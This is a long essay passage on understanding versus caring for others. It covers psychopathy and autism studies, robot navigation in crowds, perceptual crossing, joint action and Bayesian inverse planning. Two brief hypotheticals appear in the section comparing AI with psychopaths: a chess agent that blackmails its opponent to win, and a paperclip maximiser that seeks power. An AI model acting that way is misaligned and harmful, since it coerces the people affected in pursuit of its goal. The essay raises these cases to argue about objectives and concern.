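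Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, showed 92 healthy adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked 45 questions about what the characters thought, felt and intended. Adults who rated themselves as more callous and exploitative made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into a scene. Sharp and Vanwoerden had used the same film with adolescents and found that the more callous ones read too much into it more often. The adults may have learned to work out feelings by reasoning, while the adolescents still relied on emotion. But Gillespie and Abu-Akel's sample was mostly young women and had higher average scores for psychopathic traits than other community samples, so the result needs repeating.

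On average, psychopaths seem to be a little worse than other people at understanding others and more clearly deficient in sharing others' feelings. The popular picture of psychopaths who understand everyone perfectly and feel nothing is therefore too simple. Some individuals may be excellent at reading people, but we can't tell how many from group averages.

### Boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys

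If understanding people and caring about them are separate, there should also be people who have trouble understanding others but still care about them. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, looked for both patterns among 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers reported serious conduct problems and a callous, unemotional manner. Another 21 were autistic, 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, and 31 formed a comparison group.

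One test of understanding was a story about a boy who hides shared chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of sight. The researchers asked where the girl thought it was. They then revealed that she had been watching through a window without the boy knowing, and asked where he thought she would look. In another test, the boys in the study described cartoons in which two triangles moved as if, for example, one was tricking the other. They earned more points for saying that one triangle intended to affect the other's mind.

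To measure concern, the researchers asked each boy to imagine being aggressive towards another boy, sometimes to get something he wanted. Each boy then rated how much he would care about various results, including making the victim feel bad. He also rated how much fear or guilt he would feel in other situations.

| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
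| Chocolate story (maximum 14) | 14.00 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Intentions of the triangles (maximum 20) | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.75 |
| Own fear (maximum 4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (maximum 4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

The autistic boys scored significantly below the comparison boys on both tests of understanding but reported as much concern for victims. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from the comparison boys in understanding, but when the aggression was a way to get something, they said they would care less about the victim's feelings and more about being the boss. Boys with conduct problems alone did not differ from the comparison group on any of these measures, so conduct problems alone did not account for the lack of concern.

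Jones and colleagues used teachers' ratings of callousness to choose the boys with psychopathic tendencies, which partly predetermined the result for concern. The more informative result is that these boys could still follow the chocolate story. But almost everyone got close to full marks on it, so it was unlikely to reveal a subtle weakness. On the harder triangles task, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison boys. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but in groups this small it could easily be real.

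There is good reason to trust the autistic boys' answers about concern, because the questions stated how the other person felt. A boy might read that he had made a friend sad by forgetting his birthday, so he did not have to work out how the friend felt before he could care about it. Although the autistic boys reported ordinary concern, teachers had rated them as more callous than the comparison boys, with an average of 26.81 against 20.00 on the questionnaire.

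### The claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind

The autistic boys' average of 13.2 out of 14 is hard to reconcile with the idea that autistic people have no theory of mind, which psychologists once took very seriously. That idea goes back to Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), who gave children the Sally-Anne task. Twenty-three of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome passed, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the others, so lower general ability could not easily explain the result. Baron-Cohen and colleagues proposed that autistic children have specific difficulty attributing beliefs.

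Four of the 20 autistic children had passed, however, and later researchers found many more who could pass. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) point out that other children also fail these tasks, including many with language impairments and many deaf children with hearing parents, so a failure may reflect trouble with language rather than with beliefs. Some well-known findings did not replicate, and people's scores on one theory-of-mind test were often poor predictors of their scores on another or of their everyday social lives.

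These criticisms count heavily against a universal deficit but are compatible with a smaller average difference, such as the one Jones and colleagues found. Some of that difference could come from language or test design. Evidence on automatic perspective-taking does not support a broad deficit either. In *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, adolescents with autistic-like experiences showed about as much altercentric interference on the dot task as others, though the study measured traits rather than diagnosed autism.

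The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, questioned whether the difficulty lies only with autistic people. In 2012 he called it a "double empathy problem", a breakdown of understanding between people who experience the world differently. Although only the autistic person is diagnosed, an autistic man and his non-autistic colleague may misread each other.

If Milton is right, non-autistic people should have trouble reading autistic people. Rosanna Edey and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles to portray states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting animations made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people. The study reversed the usual test, in which autistic people interpret animations made by others.

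In another test, Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) arranged 72 adults in chains of eight, and each person passed a story to the next. Autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic ones, but mixed chains lost more of it. When Crompton and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The larger study is evidence against the idea that mixed groups communicate worse, at least on this task, but it also gives no sign that autistic people are poor at passing on information. Retelling a story may be too easy to reveal the misunderstandings Milton describes, because the speaker can repeat the words without knowing what the listener thinks.

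Trouble reading people does not imply indifference to them, whether or not the double empathy problem holds up. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies and found that autistic adults tended to have lower cognitive empathy but intact affective empathy, while adults with psychopathic traits tended to show the reverse. The pattern was less clear for children with callous traits.

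However, Maguire and colleagues also cite a study by Leno and colleagues, who found that 22 per cent of a sample of autistic adolescents scored above a cut-off for callousness that about 6 per cent of the general population would exceed. Some autistic people may be callous, as some non-autistic people are. But the questionnaires depend heavily on how a person comes across to others, and Maguire and colleagues call for better ways of identifying psychopathic traits in autistic people.

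### Comparing AI with psychopaths

Journalists have often compared AI with psychopaths, and the researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that some future systems would be "ruthless sociopaths" by default. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines what the comparison could mean. She restricts it to "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but controlled enough to hold down a job, and to AI agents designed to choose whatever action best achieves the goal they are given.

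Nerantzi argues that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but have intact instrumental rationality, the ability to find effective means to an end. For example, an agent whose only goal is to win at chess might blackmail its opponent. Both can also imitate feelings they don't have. A customer-service chatbot can recognise that a caller is angry and reply soothingly without sharing the anger.

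She concedes that AI agents and psychopaths differ greatly. There isn't enough evidence to say that any AI is conscious or can feel pain, whereas psychopaths are certainly conscious and can feel pain. An AI agent chooses how to pursue its goals but, unlike a person, cannot reconsider the goals themselves. The causes also differ, since on her account a machine lacks moral emotions only because it has no feelings at all. She tries to reduce this last difference by citing evidence that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people and that this is linked to their callousness, but tolerating more pain is still very different from feeling none.

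Nerantzi is mainly interested in criminal responsibility. The law generally holds psychopaths responsible for their crimes, yet many scholars deny that AI could be responsible, partly because it lacks moral emotions. She points out that this lack should count the same way for both, so if it doesn't excuse psychopaths, it cannot by itself excuse machines, though their lack of consciousness still might.

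The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether a machine is indifferent to people. Moral emotions help to explain why humans care about one another, but a machine doesn't need them if concern means giving weight to people in its objective. Suppose a chess agent has no feelings, but its objective heavily penalizes harm to its opponent. It will not blackmail the opponent if the penalty outweighs the value of winning. Nerantzi could reply that the agent isn't responding to a moral reason. That may matter for whether we should praise the agent, but it doesn't change whether the agent blackmails its opponent.

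The word "psychopath" also implies motives that a machine need not have. The boys in Jones and colleagues' study wanted to be the boss, and other psychopathic people may want money or excitement. The paperclip maximiser might seek power to make more paperclips, but it would have no wish to humiliate anyone, so a person watching for arrogance or cruelty could miss the danger.

Finally, a psychopath can tell that he is dealing with a person. Nerantzi counts an AI agent as in touch with its surroundings if it can process its sensor data, but the hospital robot does this and still cannot tell a nurse from a trolley. Calling it psychopathic would credit it with an understanding of people that it does not have.

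### What the human cases can establish about machines

The human evidence shows that someone can understand other people well without caring about them to the usual degree. Psychopaths' understanding may still be incomplete. Nerantzi describes research in which some of them, asked why it is wrong to hit a child, answered that it isn't socially acceptable. But someone who gives that answer can still know how to frighten the child.

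Studies of psychopathy support a lower w in the swindler's formula for people who understand others fairly well, but they do not show that a person can understand others and have no concern for them at all. The boys with psychopathic tendencies still rated their own guilt at 2.89 out of 4, though some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The claim that w could be exactly zero in a machine does not depend on these studies, because it follows from how an objective works.

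We also cannot infer from human studies how often understanding and concern will separate in machines, because engineers can build one without the other. People acquire both while growing up among other people, and the same brain damage or bad childhood can harm both. This may be why even psychopathic groups do slightly worse at understanding people.

Conclusions drawn from people can mislead us about machines. Nerantzi discusses Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who became emotionally flat after a brain tumour and surgery and could no longer settle on a time for a doctor's appointment. A chess program has no emotions but chooses its moves well, so we can't infer from Elliot that a machine without emotions will make bad decisions. It would be just as risky to assume that a machine that reads people well will be kind because most people who read others well are kind.

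Autism research suggests that awkward or hurtful behaviour is poor evidence of indifference. The adults who rated the autistic boys as callous were judging outward behaviour, as we do when a robot bumps into somebody. The reverse mistake, treating indifference as a lack of understanding, could be dangerous. Jones and colleagues warn that training boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognise emotions might only make them better at manipulating their victims.

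## Perceiving and responding to other agents without a model of their minds

Two strangers who reach a doorway at the same moment usually get through without either wondering what the other believes. One slows down and the other carries on. A machine that could manage such encounters just by tracking what people do would be sensitive to their presence without having a theory of mind. That sensitivity is part of social awareness in the narrow sense.

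### Telling agents from objects

Motion alone can make something look like an agent. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened, and all but one described the shapes as living things, usually people. Jones and colleagues later used the same idea in the cartoon triangles they showed to boys.

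The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the students must have relied on how they moved. Psychologists have since studied several cues of this kind, and a programmer could write a test for each:

- **Self-propelled motion.** Agents start, speed up and turn when nothing has touched them. A program that tracks positions can calculate each thing's acceleration and check whether gravity or a collision would account for it.
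- **Goal-directed paths.** Agents tend to take a short route to where they are going and to change it when something blocks the way. The program can divide the length of the shortest open route by the length of the route taken. A nurse who goes round a trolley to reach the fridge scores close to 1, and a balloon that drifts there on a draught scores much less.
- **Contingent response.** Agents react. A robot can stop, wait and start again, and check whether the other thing's movement changes soon afterwards more often than it otherwise would.

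All three of these tests misclassify some things. A clockwork toy propels itself, a ball in a gutter takes a direct route to the drain, and an automatic door responds to whoever approaches, so each passes a test without being an agent. All three tests also miss some agents, such as a nurse standing still and reading a chart.

In 2021 two groups of researchers tested whether machine-learning systems could infer goals from motion, as babies seem to. Both borrowed a method from infant research, in which the observer sees what an agent usually does and researchers then measure the observer's surprise at a new event. Babies show surprise by looking longer, while a program's surprise is measured by its prediction error. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, a shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. A system that predicts the shape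 will return to the old spot has learned the location rather than the goal. In AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, a character might jump over a wall to reach something, and a system should show surprise if the character still jumps after the wall is gone. The neural networks Gandhi's team tested mostly failed. Shu's team found that a model with built-in planning handled new kinds of scene better than a network that had only learned from examples. Those systems are long out of date, but the tests are still a good way to distinguish a goal from a habit.

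Robots that work near people need to detect them even when they are still, so engineers usually have the robots detect people by appearance. They train a neural network on labelled photographs, use a depth camera to measure how far away each person is, and link each person's positions over time into a track. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) detected people this way as it crossed a crowded science museum, but its one camera faced forwards, so it could not see anyone beside or behind it. This kind of detector would find the nurse reading her chart, but it might also mistake a life-size cardboard cut-out for a person.

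### Gaze in vision-language models

A person's gaze shows what she has noticed and often what she will do next. A nurse who is looking at her phone is more likely to step into a robot's path than one who is looking at the robot.

A robot could use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images as well as text, to judge what a nurse is looking at. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested such models with pictures of people looking at objects. Sometimes the person's head pointed at the same object as their eyes, and sometimes at a different one. The models did much worse than humans, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head rather than the eyes. Poor image resolution and trouble naming the objects did not explain the difference. A robot using such a model would act as if a nurse facing it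 had seen it, even if she was glancing sideways at a colleague.

The fault may be fairly easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a vision model further on the task, and the result suggested that the bias comes from the training data, not the design of the networks. In *VL4Gaze* (2025), a test built from 124,000 images, even large models did not reliably describe or locate what people were looking at unless they had been trained to do so.

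*Eyes on VLM*, a comparison from May 2026, found that vision-language models were still far behind specialised programs at marking the exact spot where someone was looking, and that extra training helped without closing the gap. The models came much closer on social gaze, such as whether two people are looking at each other. This may be because people who look at each other usually also face each other, so a model that relies on head direction will often be right. Newer models may have improved, but a robot's designers would want to test them on cases where someone's head and eyes point in different directions.

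### The freezing robot problem

A robot can detect everyone in a corridor and still fail to get through it. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though people are walking through the same crowd.

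The software in question works roughly as follows:

1. It tracks each person and predicts their path over the next few seconds.
2. It gives each path the robot could take a cost, made up of the path's length and a penalty for likely collisions.
3. It starts the robot along the path with the lowest cost.
4. It repeats all this several times a second as new observations come in.

Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. If the software's estimate of a woman's sideways speed could be off by 0.3 metres per second, its prediction of her position five seconds later could be off by 1.5 metres in either direction. In a corridor three metres wide, she could be almost anywhere across it. With several people in the corridor, every path passes through a place where somebody might be.

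Better prediction seems the obvious remedy, and many researchers pursued it. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, argued that it could never be enough. Imagine that the software knows exactly where each of n pedestrians will walk. Call their paths z₁ to zₙ and the robot's own path r. The cost of a path is then

c(r, z₁, …, zₙ),

and the software can change only r. The floor stays the same size while each extra pedestrian takes up more of it, so the cost of even the best r rises as n grows. Uncertainty makes matters worse, because it spreads each pedestrian over more of the floor, but removing all the uncertainty does not create a gap where there wasn't one.

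Two pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot can force it to swerve round them, because their predicted paths leave no room between them. In fact, they would have moved apart to let it through. In one of Trautman's runs, a robot hit a wall while getting out of people's way.

Where people walk depends partly on what the robot does, so the idea of perfect prediction is slightly strange here. Software of this kind treats their paths as fixed before the robot moves, as if people could not see it. It may be excellent at telling a nurse from a trolley, but it still predicts the nurse's movement as it would a trolley's.

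### Modelling mutual avoidance

People get through crowds by making room for one another, so Trautman wanted the robot's predictions to include this. He considered assuming that people will give way to whatever the robot does, which would keep it from freezing. He rejected the idea because a robot that relied on everyone else to move would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

Instead he treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everybody's paths together. The calculation starts with a separate prediction for each agent, the robot included. For every pair of agents at every moment, it then multiplies the probability of the combined paths by

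1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they need and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. Take α as 0.99 and h as half a metre. The factor is 0.01 if the agents are in the same place, 0.40 if they are half a metre apart, 0.87 at one metre and practically 1 at two metres.

These factors multiply, so any future in which two agents stay very close for several moments becomes extremely improbable. In the shoulder-to-shoulder case, the two people and the robot are unlikely to all carry straight on. It is much more likely that the people will move apart a little and the robot will go between them. The software finds the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its own path in that combination. The formula is crude because it treats every pair the same way, so it tends to predict that a couple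 walking arm in arm will drift apart. But it doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than assuming that nobody reacts.

If a man doesn't make room and keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations of his movement come to outweigh the general expectation that he will yield, and the robot goes round him. Trautman notes that the man may not have seen the robot, or may have seen it and decided not to move. The software handles both cases in the same way because it represents only where he goes. A warning beep would help only if he hadn't seen the robot, so a robot would have to keep track of what he has noticed to choose when to beep.

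The formula also contains nothing about people's welfare. The robot keeps its distance because agents in general keep their distance, and the calculation would be the same even if collisions didn't hurt anyone.

### What the crowd trials measured

Trautman tested his planner at lunchtime in a dining hall at Caltech. The robot had to cross six metres of floor at no more than 0.3 metres per second while students hurried between food and drink stations. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the software made predictions for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman followed the robot and pressed an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or wall and no one seemed to be avoiding the collision. He counted those runs as unsafe.

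| How the software predicted people's paths | Runs attempted | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with several possible destinations each | 126 | 63% |
| With mutual avoidance, one destination each | 89 | 28% |
| With mutual avoidance, several possible destinations each | 108 | 19% |

The version in the middle row had a poorer model of where each person was heading than the version in the top row, yet it was unsafe less than half as often. Accounting for people's reactions improved safety more than having a better model of their destinations. The independent planner often failed by creeping along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough.

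A simpler planner, based on a method museum robots used in the 1990s, looked only half a second ahead and picked the fastest speed that seemed safe. When there was more than about one person per two square metres, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out.

Trautman concluded that his best planner performed about as well as human drivers operating the robot by remote control, even as crowds approached one person per square metre. Its successful runs did take about as long as theirs, but it was less safe. He never had to stop a human driver, whereas the planner was unsafe in all five of its runs in the densest crowds. Trautman decided when to press the stop button himself, which could have biased the results towards his own method, but such bias alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 63 per cent against 19 per cent.

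Later robots are faster and carry their own sensors. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) avoids much of the problem by following a person who is going its way, so it can use the space others make for that person. It travelled along a 150-metre university corridor past more than 40 people at up to one metre per second, and switched to another person when the one it was following slowed down. The robot in *HiCrowd* also joins the flow of pedestrians. It crossed a museum 20 times on a holiday, often with about ten people around it, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing.

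Twenty successes are encouraging but not conclusive, because a robot that failed one crossing in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row. Collisions occurred in the 48 real-world trials described in *CoopUQ* (2026), mainly in narrow corridors with more pedestrians, where a robot surrounded by people sometimes hit the wall. Trautman's independent planner had the same problem more than a decade earlier.

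These robots are difficult to compare. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test crowds denser than the developers planned for. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), on robots that guide blind people, still describes freezing as an "ongoing challenge". Mutual avoidance removes the reason independent planners must eventually freeze, but it doesn't guarantee a way through every crowd, and even people get stuck in crowds.

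### Perceptual crossing

The crowd robots need a detector to identify people. Two agents can sometimes find each other without such a detector, simply because both are looking.

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, reduced social contact to almost nothing to see whether people could still recognise it. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, describe the experiment in detail. Two blindfolded people each move a cursor left and right along a line whose ends join up. Whenever a cursor crosses something, its owner feels a touch on one finger, and the touch is the same whatever the thing is. Each person can meet three things:

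- the other person's cursor;
- an object that stays still;
- a "shadow", which stays at a set distance from the other person's cursor and copies its every movement.

The task is to click a mouse button when you meet the other person. The shadow moves exactly as that person does, so movement alone can't distinguish the two. The only difference is that when someone crosses the other person's cursor, both of them feel it, but when someone crosses the shadow, the other person feels nothing.

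Without any training, participants gave correct responses about 70 per cent of the time. They were about equally likely to click after crossing the partner as after crossing the shadow, so the data do not support the idea that they noticed which moving object responded to them. Most of their clicks were correct because they met the partner more often than the shadow. People who feel a touch tend to turn back to find it again. If both people feel it, both turn back and they keep meeting. If one has only met the shadow, the other goes on searching elsewhere and takes the shadow away.

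The still object accounted for about 33 per cent of all touches, the shadow for about 15 per cent and the partner for the remaining 52 per cent or so. Someone who ignored the still object and clicked indiscriminately on anything that moved would therefore be right about 78 per cent of the time (52 out of 67). A few mistaken clicks on the still object would lower that to roughly the level that people achieved.

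Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen found that two-month-olds interact happily with their mothers over a live video link but become distressed when they see a recording of the same behaviour. Some psychologists inferred that babies have an inborn mechanism for detecting whether someone is responding to them. Perceptual crossing suggests a simpler possibility, in which the interaction with a recording breaks down without any such mechanism and the baby reacts to the breakdown.

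### Simulated agents that tell a live partner from a recording

Di Paolo and colleagues built simulated agents to find out how simple a mechanism could perform the task. Each agent had a small neural network that turned touches into movement. The researchers started with random networks, kept those that scored best, made slightly altered copies of them and repeated the process many times.

The first agents learned to stop at whatever they touched, which worked only if they happened to meet each other first. The agents started to move back and forth over what they had found, as people do, only after the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it.

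These agents soon learned to avoid being caught by the shadow, but they had much more trouble with the still object, because two agents that keep turning back towards each other always meet in the middle, and so each feels to the other like something that stays still. The successful agents told the two apart by how long the touch lasted. A cursor moving at one unit per step takes four steps to pass over a still object four units wide, but only two if the object is moving at the same speed in the opposite direction. The still object therefore seems bigger, and when the researchers made it smaller, the agents mistook it for a partner.

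In another simulation, closer to the study of babies, one agent met either a live partner or a recording of that partner from an earlier meeting. It scored points for staying in contact with the live partner and for leaving the recording. The successful agents behaved in much the same way at the start of both kinds of meeting. When the agent then moved slightly out of position, a live partner adjusted and brought it back, but the recording continued unchanged and the two never regained their coordination. Random errors in the agent's sensors were likewise corrected in live meetings but accumulated in meetings with the recording.

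The agents' scores rewarded them for moving away from recordings, so it isn't surprising that they learned to do so. The simulation shows that an agent can do this without comparing its partner's behaviour with its own and concluding that somebody is there. It doesn't show whether babies do it the same way.

The method detects whether a partner is responsive, not whether it has a mind. The simulated partners passed even though they were tiny networks with no beliefs. A program that turned back whenever something touched it might well pass for a person in the human experiment too.

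### Interaction theory and participatory sense-making

The standard theories of how we understand other people describe a process inside one person's head. According to one, we apply an informal theory of how minds work. According to another, we imagine ourselves in the other person's position. In 2001 the philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed interaction theory, which holds that we seldom need to do either. On his view, when a colleague scowls and slams a drawer, we see that she is angry without having to infer it, because the scowl and the slam are part of her anger. Gallagher thinks that this direct perception, together with our own part in the exchange, is enough for us to understand others in most everyday encounters.

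The mutual-avoidance robot gives this view some support. It handled a lunchtime crowd much better after its designer gave it a model of how people respond to one another. The model included no beliefs, but it did include destinations, which are simple goals, and adding more of them reduced unsafe runs from 28 to 19 per cent. So some information about people's goals helps slightly, even for crossing a cafeteria.

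The philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo go further with their idea of participatory sense-making. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, explain it with two people who meet in a hallway and keep stepping to the same side. Neither wants this, so their intentions can't explain it. The pattern keeps going for a few seconds because each person's correction provokes the other's. On this view, some social interactions sustain themselves regardless of what the participants intend, and through them people make sense of things that they could not have made sense of alone.

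Zebrowski and McGraw also cite an experiment by Reed and colleagues, in which people moved a handle to bring a mark onto a target. Some worked alone, and others had handles linked to a partner's without their knowing it. The pairs were faster, although they often pushed against each other and many thought their partner was getting in the way.

Something similar to the hallway scene happened in Trautman's dining hall when a student walked up to inspect the robot. The robot stopped and began turning on the spot to find a clear path. The student realised what it was doing and made a game of moving round to stay in front of it. The robot kept turning, without recognising that this was a game. Trautman's team came to call this the "robot dance".

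De Jaegher and Di Paolo count such an exchange as participatory sense-making only if the participants are also autonomous, meaning that each is a precarious system whose own activity keeps it in existence. Animals meet this condition because they die if they stop eating, but a robot that somebody else charges and repairs does not. Zebrowski and McGraw want to leave room for robots, and cite Di Paolo's suggestion that acquiring and maintaining habits might provide the autonomy that animals get from keeping themselves alive. They also recommend "sociomorphing", a term from Johanna Seibt and colleagues for responding to the social capacities that a non-human really has, instead of imagining human ones. People already do this with dogs, for example when they undress in front of them without embarrassment.

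The simulated agents are a problem for this account. They had nothing at stake and no habits beyond their wiring, but their meetings sustained themselves and recovered from disturbances, as the hallway pattern does. Either participatory sense-making does not require living things, or an interaction can sustain itself without anyone making sense of anything. The second seems more plausible, because although the agent leaves the recording, it would be a stretch to say that the recording means something to it.

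The interaction also does not explain everything about how the agents behave. The early agents, which stopped at whatever they touched, were on the same line and faced the same task, but they could not reliably find each other. Each agent needed a different internal network before the interaction could sustain itself. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that many good explanations may combine what individuals do with what happens between them. On this view, interactionism is a useful correction but does not replace studying the individual.

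### Joint action with a machine

People who avoid each other in a corridor cooperate only minimally, since each just wants to get past, but two people moving a patient's bed share a goal. Philosophers call this joint action. The best-known account, Michael Bratman's, requires that each person intend that they act together, that their plans fit together, and that all this be common knowledge between them. Robots and toddlers are unlikely to meet these demanding conditions, although toddlers seem to do things together with adults all the time.

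Strasser (2018), in *Social Cognition and Artificial Agents*, argues that philosophers have based their standard for joint action on sophisticated adults and should lower it. She proposes a minimal account that could include artificial agents, building on two ideas that other researchers developed for infants and animals. One is minimal mindreading, which means keeping track of what others have encountered without fully representing their beliefs. The other is a minimal sense of commitment. In the version by John Michael and colleagues, a person can feel committed just because someone is relying on her, even if she hasn't promised anything.

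A hospital robot that takes one end of the bed has to represent the goal and its own share of the work, and monitor the nurse well enough to match her speed. Cordula Vesper and colleagues suggested in 2010 that joint action may not require much more than this, and that an agent need not always represent its partner's task. They added that partners can help by making their own movements easy to predict. The dining-hall robot did this by accident. It kept turning while it looked for a way through, so people could see that it was trying to go somewhere, whereas they wondered if a robot that had stopped completely was switched off.

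Commitment is harder to supply. If the robot's reward depends only on its own deliveries, it may let go of the bed halfway along the corridor when an urgent delivery comes in. Its designers could penalise it for abandoning a task someone is relying on. That would make it a more dependable partner, but it would still give no weight to anything else that happened to the nurse.

Strasser is right that too strict a standard for joint action would exclude much real cooperation. But lowering the standard could make "joint action" cover any machine that adjusts to people, including an automatic door. Requiring a shared goal and some resistance to abandoning it is enough to exclude the door.

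### Absent people and false beliefs

Everything described so far depends on the other agent being present, as when the robot and the student react to each other. But much of social life concerns people who are somewhere else. Suppose the robot sees somebody move the insulin to the bottom shelf at six in the evening, and a nurse who last used the fridge that morning comes on duty at ten. To leave her a useful note, the robot has to act while she is away and it has no scowl or rhythm of hers to respond to.

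False beliefs are hard to detect from behaviour alone, even when the person is present. Sally walks back into the room the same way whether or not she saw Anne move the chocolate. Her behaviour reveals her belief only when she reaches for the basket, which is too late to warn her. To warn her in time, an observer has to use what happened while she was away.

An interactionist can reply that such cases are less common than the false-belief task suggests, and that children may learn to handle them only through years of face-to-face contact. Gallagher adds that we often make sense of people through stories, which teach us what someone in a given situation is likely to do. This may all be true, but a story about a nurse who goes to the wrong shelf helps the robot only if it recognises that tonight's nurse is in the same position, and she is in that position because she missed the move. How someone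 acquired an ability is also a separate question from what the ability consists of.

Minimal mindreading goes a little further. In Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's 2013 version, an observer records where each person last encountered each object and expects them to act as if it is still there. A robot could do this with a simple table. Sally's entry for the chocolate would be "basket" if she was out of the room when it was moved and "box" if she watched, so the robot would correctly predict where she looks in both versions of the story. It could use the same table to decide whether the night nurse needs a note.

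That table already goes beyond interaction, because it is a record about one particular person, which the robot keeps while she is away and which can differ from the facts. It can also easily be wrong about what she knows. If a colleague has told the nurse about the insulin over the phone, she knows where it is even though she has not been near the fridge. A robot that sees her walk straight to the bottom shelf could correct its record, but only if it can infer what she believes from what she does.

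## How an artificial agent infers beliefs and goals

A nurse who reaches straight for the bottom shelf of the fridge may want insulin and have heard that it is there now, or she may want the milk. Her action depends on both her beliefs and her goals, so an observer who sees only the action has to infer them together.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from beliefs and goals and ends with an action. A nurse who wants insulin and believes it is on the top shelf plans to reach there. Inverse planning starts from an observed action and looks for the beliefs and goals that would make it a sensible choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, compare this to vision, which works back from an image to the scene that produced it. In their example, a woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind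 about where she was going, or she may be rushing to her next errand after posting a letter. Because many combinations of beliefs and goals would explain the same movements, the observer needs some idea beforehand of which are likely.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two considerations:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

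The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how probable the observer thought each combination of belief and desire was before seeing the action. The term before it is how probable the action would be for somebody with that belief and desire, which a model of planning supplies. The observer multiplies the two terms for every combination, then divides by the total so the results add up to 1.

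Suppose a colleague walks up to a desk with two drawers. She wants either a pen or a key, and an observer thinks these are equally likely. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance she believes that pens are on the left and keys on the right, and a 20 per cent chance she believes the reverse. He also assumes a 0.9 probability that she will open the drawer she thinks holds what she wants, since people sometimes make mistakes. She opens the left drawer.

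| She wants | She believes pens are | Prior | Probability of opening left | Prior × probability | Divided by the total (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Left | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Pen | Right | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Key | Left | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Key | Right | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The two "pen" rows add up to 0.74, so the observer is now fairly confident that she wants a pen. But the two rows in which she believes pens are on the left still add up to 0.8, so his estimate of her belief hasn't changed. Her choice is no evidence for one belief over the other, because he had thought she was equally likely to want either object, and whichever belief she held, she would have gone to the left drawer for one of them.

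She then mentions that she was looking for the key. The "pen" rows drop out, leaving 0.04 for the usual belief and 0.09 for the reversed one. The probability that either she or the observer has the drawers the wrong way round rises from 0.2 to 0.09 / 0.13, or about 0.69. The observer had to know something about what she wanted before he could learn what she believed, but he didn't have to be certain. If he had been 80 per cent sure from the start that she wanted the key, seeing her open the left drawer would have raised the probability of the reversed belief from 0.2 to about 0.42.

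The allowance for slips matters because, if the observer had assumed that people always open the right drawer, one absent-minded reach would have made him certain of a belief she didn't hold. Such models usually set the allowance by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how well the action serves the agent's goal. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and when β is very large, it nearly always takes the best action. In the drawer example, a 0.9 probability of opening the right drawer means that β times the difference in value between the two drawers is about 2.2.

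### The food-truck experiment

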